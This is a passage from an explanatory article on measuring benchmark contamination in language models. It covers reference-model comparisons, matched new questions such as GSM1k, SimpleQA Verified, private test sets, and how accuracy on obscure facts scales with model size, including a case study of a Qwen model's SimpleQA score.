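|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Reference | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The reference model's drop suggests that the new questions are about 4 points harder. Subtracting it from the suspect's drop gives

Excess inflation = (52 − 38) − (40 − 36) = 10 points

The result is "excess" inflation because it leaves out any inflation that the two models share. If exposure had added 3 points to the reference model's public score, the new questions would be only 1 point harder and the suspect's full inflation would be 13 points. The safest reference is a model that finished training before the benchmark came out.

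With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error combines the chance variation in all four scores:

√[(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.38 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 1,000] ≈ 3.1 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points, so the excess inflation is probably between 4 and 16 points. With only 200 questions in each set, the margin would be 13.5 points and the same result could easily be chance.

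There are two cheap ways to narrow the margin. If the public benchmark is SimpleQA, the evaluator can use all 4,326 of its questions instead of 1,000, which cuts the margin to 4.7 points without any more writing. The other way uses the fact that both models answer the same questions, and tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose that on 22% of the public questions only the suspect is right and on 10% only the reference is right, and that the corresponding figures for the new questions are 15% and 13%. The standard error is then

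√[(0.32 − 0.12²) / 1,000 + (0.28 − 0.02²) / 1,000] ≈ 2.4 points

and the margin is again about 4.7 points.

The subtraction assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That is reasonable for models with similar scores, but models that predate a benchmark are often much weaker than the suspect. If the reference had scored 8% on the public questions and 6% on the new ones, subtracting the drops would give 14 − 2 = 12 points of excess inflation. But the reference's odds of a correct answer would have fallen by about a quarter. If the suspect's odds fell by the same proportion, its score of 38% on the new questions would correspond to 45.5% on the public ones without exposure, and inflation would be only 6.5 points. When the two methods disagree this much, the evaluator needs a stronger reference model, or several.

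### Matching the questions

A poorly matched set of new questions can create a drop in score or hide one, and the margin of error doesn't reflect this. Comparing with a reference model corrects only for differences between the question sets that affect both models equally.

Topic and answer type are the easiest to match, because anyone can count them in the public benchmark. SimpleQA leans towards dates and people's names, and Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. If the suspect model correctly answers 60% of questions about people but 30% of those about dates, a new set with ten percentage points more questions about dates and ten fewer about people would lower its score by 3 points.

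The new questions should come from the same kind of source as SimpleQA's questions, but not from the same pages. Changing the year in "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" to 2011 keeps the topic, answer type and source the same. If a developer had trained a model heavily on the pages that SimpleQA cites, the model would do well on both questions, and comparing its scores on them wouldn't reveal the heavy training. Questions from comparable pages that SimpleQA doesn't cite would reveal it.

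Obscurity is the hardest property to match. Writers can compare how many people view a page or how many websites state the fact, but these measures only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text. Writers should also repeat the benchmark's own filter, such as SimpleQA's rule that an OpenAI model had to get the question wrong. Skipping the filter would make the new questions easier, especially for the models OpenAI used, while filtering with a newer model would make them harder, especially for that model and related ones.

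The evaluator should write new questions about old facts. An older model can't have seen questions about newer facts, but those questions are a poor match for a test of older knowledge such as SimpleQA, whose answers were all available by the end of 2023. If 10% of the new questions were about events after a model's training ended and it knew 40% of the other answers, it would score 36%, and the missing 4 points would have nothing to do with exposure. The reference model wouldn't correct for this, because it is usually older than the suspect. It would lose more points, and the comparison would understate the suspect's inflation.

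### GSM1k

The best-known use of matched new questions is in mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that the data company Scale AI modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and, without using a language model, wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,419 remained after a second annotator tried to solve them, and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers then discarded 170 more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The project paid annotators about $180,000, including for the checks, or roughly $150 per finished problem.

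The researchers checked how well GSM1k matches GSM8K in three ways. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release each scored about the same on both sets. This last check is weak, because GPT-2 XL, the largest version of one of them, solved under 1% of either set.

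Neither human test fully applies to SimpleQA. Annotators could still look for the odd one out, but hardly anyone could answer enough of the questions from memory to compare their difficulty. Older models are better for that comparison, provided they know a reasonable share of the answers.

Some of the results were:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
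| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Of the 63 models in the full results, 17 dropped by more than the usual 1.96 standard errors and two rose by that much. Chance alone would produce one or two of each. With Claude 3 Opus as the reference, Math-Shepherd's excess inflation is 7.2 + 2.2 = 9.4 points, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude had seen GSM8K.

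Zhang and colleagues suspected that the strongest models did well on GSM1k because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone. The highest scores also had little room for inflation, because a model that can solve 93% of the problems without having seen them can gain at most 7 percentage points from exposure.

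These explanations apply less to factual questions. A model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem, but it can't work out who won an obscure award. Memorising SimpleQA answers doesn't help a model with new questions. Most models would also miss many SimpleQA questions if they hadn't seen the answers, so memorisation can inflate their scores substantially.

The GSM1k results also show that a drop can have causes other than exposure. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model, which graded solutions during training, passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, hardly dropped.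 Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. Matched new questions measure the combined effect of all these causes, so the result can be larger than inflation as defined here, which covers only exposure.

The researchers kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. A release lets outsiders check the problems, but the set can then no longer serve as unseen questions for models trained afterwards.

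### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified by cutting the original SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000, though it is sometimes mistaken for a new set of questions. They reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step of the cutting.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
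| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove non-numerical questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numerical questions whose sources differ by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5 |
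| Accept a range of values for some numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Correcting errors made the benchmark easier, so Haas and colleagues finished by removing the easiest questions to leave developers room to improve. They also instructed the grading model to ignore extra information around a direct answer and to count a list of candidate answers as "not attempted" unless the answering model settles on one.

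None of these steps removes exposure. All 1,000 questions come from a file that has been public since 2024, and a model that trained on that file has seen all of them. Cleaning can even help such a model a little, because the grader is then less likely to reject an answer the model learned from the file.

Haas and colleagues replaced some wrong reference answers in SimpleQA with the right ones, and these corrections offer a small test for exposure. A model that still gives the old answer may have learned it from the original file. It may also have learned it from the web page that misled the annotator, so the evaluator should check whether models from before SimpleQA's release make the same mistake.

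### Score drops caused by selection

A drop in score from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified is also not a sign of contamination. When several questions shared a source page, Haas and colleagues kept, where possible, one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. They used the same rule when removing similar questions and balancing the topics. This selection lowers the scores of those three models even if they have never seen the benchmark, and probably also the scores of models that know much the same facts.

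The effect can be strong in a simplified case. Suppose a model knows a random 40% of the answers, and an evaluator keeps one question from each pair, choosing one the model missed whenever possible. The model will know the answer to the kept question only if it knew both answers, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs. Its score therefore falls from 40% to 16% without any exposure. The real effect was much smaller, because all three models had to miss a question and many questions had no close competitor.

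Haas and colleagues found four statistically significant changes in F-score among 13 models. GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4, while o4-mini rose by 2.9. The other nine changes ranged from −1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +1.9 for o3. GPT-4o helped select the questions, and the two Claude models are direct successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so question selection is the obvious explanation for all three drops.

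The calculation is meaningful only if the suspect model hasn't seen the questions in the second set. SimpleQA Verified is therefore unsuitable as the new set, because a model that had trained on the original SimpleQA file would have seen both sets. An evaluator who used it anyway, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the suspect and o4-mini as the reference, would wrongly calculate an excess inflation of 4.4 + 2.9 = 7.3 points.

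### Factual tests with hidden questions

Benchmark developers can avoid most of the matching problem by writing all the questions for a new benchmark together and publishing only half. If they split the questions at random, the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so a lower score on the private half is evidence of inflation even without a reference model.

FACTS Parametric has the right structure for this. According to Cheng and colleagues, it has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions on topics that many users ask about. They kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered incorrectly without search. They did not filter questions with the commercial models they planned to compare, which prevents the kind of selection effect seen in SimpleQA Verified. However, the five open-weight models would score close to zero because they had already failed every question,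 and related models may also be at a disadvantage.

Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the two halves, so the paper doesn't show whether any model does better on the public half. If exposure adds 10 points to the score on the public questions, the average rises by only 5. Publishing the two scores separately would be simple and informative, because for a model scoring near 50%, chance produces a gap of more than about 4 points only one time in twenty.

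The published scores allow a rough comparison between two Gemini models. On SimpleQA Verified, which is entirely public, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3% in tests by Haas and colleagues, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% in launch figures reproduced by Kellogg (2025), a gain of 16.8 points. On FACTS Parametric, which is half private, the same models scored 63.2% and 76.4%, a gain of 13.2 points. The gain was 3.6 points larger on the public benchmark, which is within the 5-point margin of error. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, and exposure to the public half of FACTS would shrink the difference. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether there is inflation.

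The testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps most of the 6,000 questions in its AA-Omniscience benchmark private (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes them from authoritative sources, revises or discards ambiguous ones, and tests their difficulty on models from many developers. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 36%.

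GPT-5 scored 50.9% on SimpleQA Verified, 12 points higher than on AA-Omniscience. The difference doesn't measure inflation, because AA-Omniscience tests specialist knowledge rather than trivia and its instructions are to answer only when confident. The two benchmarks are more alike in the age of the information they cover. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the information needed for each AA-Omniscience question first became public, and fewer than 2% of the questions had a date in 2025. Writers of new SimpleQA questions could estimate dates the same way and exclude anything that became public after 2023.

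### What private questions cannot guarantee

Testing a commercial model on a private set exposes the questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. The answers aren't sent, but a developer who kept the questions could easily look them up. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but as a precaution they held back a few finished problems from all testing. If a later model did better on the problems they had sent than on those they had held back, that would suggest a leak. The reserve needs to be fairly large, because with 1,000 used questions and 100 in reserve, the gap would have to be about 10 percentage points to stand out from chance. An evaluator can reduce the risk by getting the developer to agree not to store the questions, or by replacing part of the set after each round of testing.

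Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes. Haas and colleagues could examine sources for 1,218 SimpleQA questions only because OpenAI had published the questions, and they removed 145 (12%) because of ambiguous or conflicting answers. If a private set has more wrong reference answers than the public one, models score lower on it, and a model that never saw the public questions can look contaminated. A reference model corrects for part of this effect.

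Another concern is that Google owns Kaggle, the data science platform that, according to Google DeepMind, holds the private FACTS questions and runs the tests. Google's own models compete on the leaderboard. The results would be easier to trust if an independent organisation held the questions, or if an auditor had access to a random sample of them.

A 2026 study seems to cast doubt on whether keeping questions private does any good. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models have become too close to tell apart, and measure this with an index:

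S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index approaches 1 as the top five scores converge. The researchers class values of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were in that range.

This result is weak evidence about contamination, because the index doesn't measure whether scores are inflated. Five models can have similar scores because they have all memorised the answers or because they all know the subject equally well. Contamination can even lower the index. If four models score about 50% and contamination raises a fifth model's score to 70%, the scores spread out and the benchmark looks less saturated. LiveBench, whose questions are regularly updated to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 with leading scores of around 79%.

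The comparison is also statistically weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also compared how saturated the benchmarks were at one point in time, so it did not directly test the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate *faster*.

The index uses a loose definition of a tie. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions is treated as if it had about 32. When scores are near 50%, such a benchmark can count as highly saturated even if the top five models are spread over more than 7 points, although an ordinary test on 1,000 questions would find a significant difference between the first and the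 fifth.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful. This is sensible advice about saturation, since models will eventually learn to answer even hidden questions if the subject is easy enough. But it gives no reason to expect inflated scores on questions a model has never seen.

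## Comparing small and large models

Larger models usually answer more questions about obscure facts correctly than smaller ones do, so a small model beating a large one on a closed-book test is surprising. To decide whether such a result suggests that the small model was trained on the test questions, an evaluator needs to know how closely accuracy follows size among models that were not.

### How accuracy rises with size

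Accuracy on rare facts rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found this pattern in 2023 in one family of models, BLOOM. Li attributes it to how often facts appear in text. A few facts appear on thousands of pages and most on only a handful, and a model with more capacity can learn facts that appear less often.

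To test the relation across developers, Li built a benchmark called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six missed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions as probably ambiguous because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

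| Tier | Landmark model | Example question | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? (Oslo) | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? (Edward Elgar) | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? (1938) | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? (1980) | 29.7 |
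| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? (1810) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? (2006) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? (Canada) | 2.2 |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly for the two easiest tiers. Another 557 come from Wikidata, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. The other 97 are handwritten or left over from earlier versions. Li later removed 89 questions, nearly all because several people or places shared the name in the question, leaving 1,311. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers, and wrong answers and refusals both score zero.

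For 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A model with 10 billion parameters should therefore score about 40%, one with 100 billion 56%, and one with a trillion 72%. The R² of the fit is 0.910, so size accounts for 91% of the variance in the scores.

This R² somewhat overstates how closely models follow the line, because Li left out models that refused unusually often or that later training had degraded. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, size alone gave an R² of 0.815.

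The slope also follows partly from how the tiers were built. Kimi K2.5 is 3.3 factors of ten larger than the smallest landmark, and each of the four steps between them should add about one tier, or a seventh of the score. The four steps together should therefore add about 57 points, or about 17 per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 in the formula. It is more informative that dozens of models not used to define the tiers lie near the same line.

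Among the 41 models that use only some of their parameters for each token, total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters gave 0.41, so an evaluator should plot models by total size. The difference may be smaller in practice than those figures suggest. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) points out that most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R². In the first version of the study, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters.

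Newer models don't seem to know more rare facts than older ones of the same size. They do much better on many reasoning tests, and according to one estimate, the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. If that held for rare facts, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 points a month. Among models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, the top of which is about 4 points a year.

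Sturb and LawrenceC reran this analysis on the first version of the data, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and the monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They were much more critical of the rest of the work, flagging 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and finding that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion parameters. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days without review, and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

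The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative. It gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, which is too wide to be much use for estimating the size of a closed model. The line is useful for screening scores mainly with open models, whose sizes are known.

### What ten SimpleQA scores can show

Li also fitted a line to SimpleQA scores that developers had reported for ten open models. The R² was 0.904, against 0.991 for the same ten models on Li's own questions. At a fixed size, SimpleQA scores rose by only 0.03 points a month, while scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose by about 2.

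Ten models are too few to conclude that SimpleQA scores are mostly free of memorised answers, even though the scores follow model size closely and have not risen over time. With a sample that small, the 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.64 to 0.98.

Even a perfect fit would not rule out exposure. If every developer trained on copies of the benchmark and this raised every score by 10 points, the line would move up and R² would stay the same. If exposure helped large models more than small ones, as it did in the experiments with a few repetitions described earlier, the line would become steeper and could still fit well. R² falls only when exposure affects some models much more than others of similar size.

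A single inflated score could also go unnoticed. With an R² of 0.904, the typical distance from the line is 31% of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the typical distance would be almost 5 points, so a model with 5 points of inflation would look ordinary.

The looser fit for SimpleQA is not evidence of exposure either, because developers' choices alone could scatter the reported scores. Developers choose their own settings and whether to publish a score, whereas Li ran every model with one prompt and one grader.

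The flat time trend is slightly more informative. If developers had been training increasingly on SimpleQA, newer models should score higher than older ones of the same size. Ten scores make a general rise of 2 points a month unlikely, but they cannot rule out heavy exposure to SimpleQA in one or two models.

### How exposure reverses a ranking

Suppose a small model would answer 12% of a benchmark's questions correctly without exposure, and a large model that has never seen the benchmark answers 40%. The small model's training data contained 35% of the questions with their answers, and it now answers 95% of those correctly. Its score is

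0.35 × 95% + 0.65 × 12% = 33.25% + 7.8% ≈ 41%

The small model's score is inflated by 29 points, so it now ranks 1 point above the large model, although it would trail by 28 points on new questions. A 1-point lead on 1,000 questions is well within chance, but treating the two models as equals is almost as big a mistake as preferring the small one.

More generally, if a model's accuracy without exposure is s, the exposed share of the benchmark is e, and the model answers a share r of the exposed questions correctly, then

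score = s + e × (r − s)

For the small model to reach a rival's score L, the exposed share must be at least (L − s) / (r − s), which is 28/83, or 34%, in the example. The next table shows how this minimum changes if the small model remembers the exposed answers less well.

| Accuracy on exposed questions (%) | Share of the benchmark that must be exposed to reach 40% |
|---|---|
| 95 | 34% |
| 70 | 48% |
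| 50 | 74% |
| 40 or less | Impossible, or only if every question is exposed |

Leaked questions can therefore close a gap this large only if the training data contains much of the benchmark, repeated often enough for the model to memorise it.

A reversal also requires unequal exposure. If the large model had been trained on the same 35% of the questions and also answered 95% of them correctly, it would score 59%. The ranking would be right, but the gap would shrink from 28 points to 18. When two models have been trained on the same questions and have memorised them equally well, exposure shrinks the gap by the exposed share and never reverses it. A reversal is most likely when the models come from developers who prepare their data differently, or when one developer trains a small model heavily on questions and answers that the large model was never trained on.

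The small model gets 78 of the 650 unexposed questions right and the large model about 260, so looking only at them would reveal the problem. An evaluator without reliable flags can't isolate those questions, but can still notice that the small model's score is too high for its size.

### Distance from the size line as a warning

To check a suspect model's score against its size, an evaluator runs a group of models of known size on the benchmark with the same prompt, grader and instruction to guess. The evaluator then fits accuracy against the logarithm of total parameters, leaving out the suspect model so that its score doesn't affect the line. The warning sign is a distance between the suspect's score and the line that is large compared with the scatter of the other models.

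Incompressible Knowledge Probes indicates how much scatter to expect in scores when models have not seen the questions. Li published the questions in spring 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The 90% range for estimating a model's size from its score is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or 8 points of accuracy. Some models fell far outside this range. The next table uses the formula above to calculate expected accuracy.

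| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Expected from size (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 284 billion | 74.8 | 63.2 | +11.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 362 million | 28.4 | 17.2 | +11.2 |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 358 billion | 72.3 | 64.8 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 77.3 | 75.1 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 60.1 | 75.1 | −15.0 |
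| Hunyuan-A13B, with reasoning | 80 billion | 36.8 | 54.5 | −17.7 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 45.6 | 65.7 | −20.1 |

Refusals explain some of the largest shortfalls. On the fifth tier, Hermes 3 answered 7% of the questions correctly and almost none incorrectly, so it declined about 93%. V4-Pro without reasoning declined about 64%. Closed models also differ in how often they decline. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 51.1% overall, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and scored 72.6%. A model that often declines can therefore have an inflated score and still fall below the fitted line. Including it in the fit can also lower the line, which makes other models' scores look suspiciously high.

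Reasoning before answering usually matters less. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without it, reasoning added 2.3 points on average and lowered the scores of 12 models. But the changes ranged from −11.0 to +17.3 points, so mixing the two settings in a comparison can by itself put a model far from the line.

Differences in training data can raise or lower a model's score. Hunyuan-A13B got 16% of the fourth-tier questions right and 83% wrong. Since it rarely declined to answer, it probably just learned fewer of these facts. Accuracy also varies with the kind of fact. After allowing for how many Wikipedia language editions cover the subject, Li found that models did 20 points better than expected on the founding years of journals and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places. Li's explanation is that a town's page usually gives its founding date only once, and most other mentions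 of the town leave it out. A model whose training data happened to include many local histories could gain a point or two on SimpleQA, which has many questions about Colombian municipalities, without having seen the benchmark.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, had little effect on factual scores in the two cases that can be checked. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.2%, compared with 56.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained the same way fell about 5 points below the line. A developer who distilled millions of factual answers might see a larger gain.

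Small models' scores also contain some noise. SmolLM2-360M scored 18% on the seventh tier, close to the 20% of GPT-5.5, while the larger SmolLM2-1.7B scored 3%. Lucky guesses or grading errors are a better explanation for the 18% than knowledge of the answers.

Most of these causes affect a model's score on every factual test, but exposure to one benchmark raises the score on that benchmark alone. The evaluator should therefore measure the suspected model's distance from the line on a second test that it can't have been trained on. If the model is 20 points above the line on the public benchmark and 15 above on the new test, it probably has a lot of factual knowledge for its size. If it is only level with the line on the new test, exposure becomes a much better explanation.

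The second test has to resemble the first closely. On Li's questions, V4-Flash and V4-Pro with reasoning are only 4 points apart (73.0% and 77.3%), but DeepSeek reported a gap of 24 points on SimpleQA Verified. The gap on Li's questions is smaller partly because the score averages over easy tiers, where both models are almost perfect, and a tier that hardly any model can answer. But even on the fifth and sixth tiers, the gaps are only 13 and 10 points. Comparing the two tests mechanically would make it look as if V4-Pro had been exposed to SimpleQA, which nobody has suggested. New questions matched to the original test avoid most of this problem.

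### The case of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507

One reported score is far enough above the line that it should be checked this way. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an update of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Both models have 235 billion parameters and use 22 billion of them for each token. Qwen reported that the new model scored 54.3% on SimpleQA.

DeepSeek's two models give a rough estimate of the score to expect from a model of a given size. They scored 34.1% and 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified with reasoning, and a line through those scores rises by about 32 points per tenfold increase in size. On that line, a model with 235 billion parameters, the size of Qwen's, would score 31.5%. Qwen's model scored 54.3%, which is 23 points higher. A model on the line would need about 1.2 trillion parameters, five times as many as Qwen's, to reach that score.

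Two models from one developer are only a rough standard for comparison, and the benchmarks are not identical. But the largest difference Haas and colleagues found between the two versions of SimpleQA was 4.4 points, so the choice of version cannot explain a 23-point gap. The comparison is also fairly favourable to Qwen, because V4-Flash did unusually well for its size on Li's questions.

With reasoning, Qwen's earlier model scored 54.7% on Incompressible Knowledge Probes, 7 points below the line and about the score expected of a model with 83 billion parameters. (The similarity to 54.3% is a coincidence, since the two tests have different questions and scales.) Li's results don't include the July model, so we can't tell from them whether the update improved its knowledge of other facts.

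A real improvement at a fixed size is possible. Li tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and its successor Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both with reasoning, and accuracy rose from 44.8% to 54.8%. The successor's slightly larger size accounts for about 1 of the 10 points. Alibaba released the successor in February 2026, before Li published the questions, so exposure to them can't account for the rest. The older model scored like a model 0.7 times its size, and the newer one scored like a model 2.4 times its size.

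The July update would have needed a much bigger change, roughly fifteenfold compared with three- or fourfold for Qwen3.5. Its predecessor scored like a model about a third of its size, while the update's SimpleQA score is typical of a model five times its size. The fifteenfold figure combines two tests that give conflicting results for the DeepSeek models, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

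If the model's accuracy without exposure were 31.5% and it answered 95% of exposed questions correctly, the share exposed would be

(54.3 − 31.5) / (95 − 31.5) ≈ 36%

or about 1,550 of the 4,326 questions. This shows only that exposure could produce the score. Heavy training on the Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA cites could produce it too, and so could a large set of synthetic questions written from those pages. Either would also make the score a poor guide to the model's knowledge of other obscure facts.

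The evidence is therefore enough to distrust 54.3% as a measure of the model's general knowledge, but not enough to say that Qwen trained on SimpleQA. Epoch AI's suspicion about Qwen3-Max-Instruct adds slightly to the evidence, because the same developer made both models. Since Alibaba has published the weights of the 235-billion-parameter models, outsiders could settle much of the question by running the question-order test, or by giving both versions matched new questions with the same prompt. If the July model also scored about 50% on the new questions, the improvement would be real.

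### Do large models win by memorising?

Conversely, large models may lead because they have memorised more of the benchmarks. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs of this in medicine. They paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers and tested them on 3,076 questions from four public benchmarks. On average, the larger model led by 8.7 points.

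To estimate how familiar each model was with the questions, the researchers showed it only the answer options and asked it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written question tested the same thing as the original. They left out one benchmark because its options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe", which left 2,576 questions for this part of the study. Each model reconstructed between 9.3% and 26.8% of these questions, and the larger model in each pair reconstructed on average 7.2 percentage points more than the smaller one.

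Every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct. In multiple choice, average accuracy was 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had the models write their own answers without seeing the options, accuracy was 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. The second gap is about twice as large partly because multiple-choice scores are close to 100% and have less room to differ. In both formats, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high on reconstructed questions as on the others.

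The published results for each model show that the larger models' lead is greater on the questions they could not reconstruct than on those they could. If familiarity with the questions explained the lead, we would expect the opposite.

| Format | Larger models' average lead on questions they could not reconstruct (points) | Larger models' average lead on questions they could reconstruct (points) |
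|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Options withheld | 12.7 | 10.7 |

Each model's accuracy here is given separately for the questions it could reconstruct and those it couldn't, so the two models in a pair are not compared on exactly the same questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked at the questions that only the larger model in a pair answered correctly. In all six pairs, the larger model reconstructed these less often than its other questions, by 6.5 points on average.

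The larger models' higher reconstruction rate could explain very little of their lead, even if familiarity fully explained the accuracy gaps between reconstructed questions and the rest. Their reconstruction rate was 7.2 percentage points higher, and familiarity would raise expected accuracy on each additional reconstructed question by 7.4 points in multiple choice. That accounts for 0.072 × 7.4, or about half a point, of their 10.1-point lead on these benchmarks. With the options withheld, it accounts for about 1 point of a 13.4-point lead.

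Reconstruction probably isn't a good test of exposure, which weakens these results. Two runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions. Both runs judged that 107 of them could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail copied from an original. In another check, the models completed half-finished questions no more accurately when the prompt named the benchmark than when it didn't.

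Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the accuracy gaps. A question about a common disease is easier to answer, and its options also make it easier to guess. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than the others (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). Difficulty could also explain why the questions that only the larger models got right were less familiar, because questions the smaller models missed were harder than average.

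The study therefore doesn't support the claim that large models score higher because they memorise benchmarks, but it doesn't rule it out either. A model could have learned an answer without being able to reconstruct the question from the answer options. Medical exams also depend less on rare facts than SimpleQA does. V4-Flash and V4-Pro tied at 86.8% across the four medical benchmarks, although V4-Pro is more than five times as large and scores far higher on SimpleQA Verified.

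Incompressible Knowledge Probes provides stronger evidence for factual questions. Most of the models in Li's study finished training before the questions were public, and accuracy still rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size. Large models would therefore lead on obscure facts even if no benchmark had leaked, because they retain more of their training data. A few exposures to a benchmark can still exaggerate that lead.

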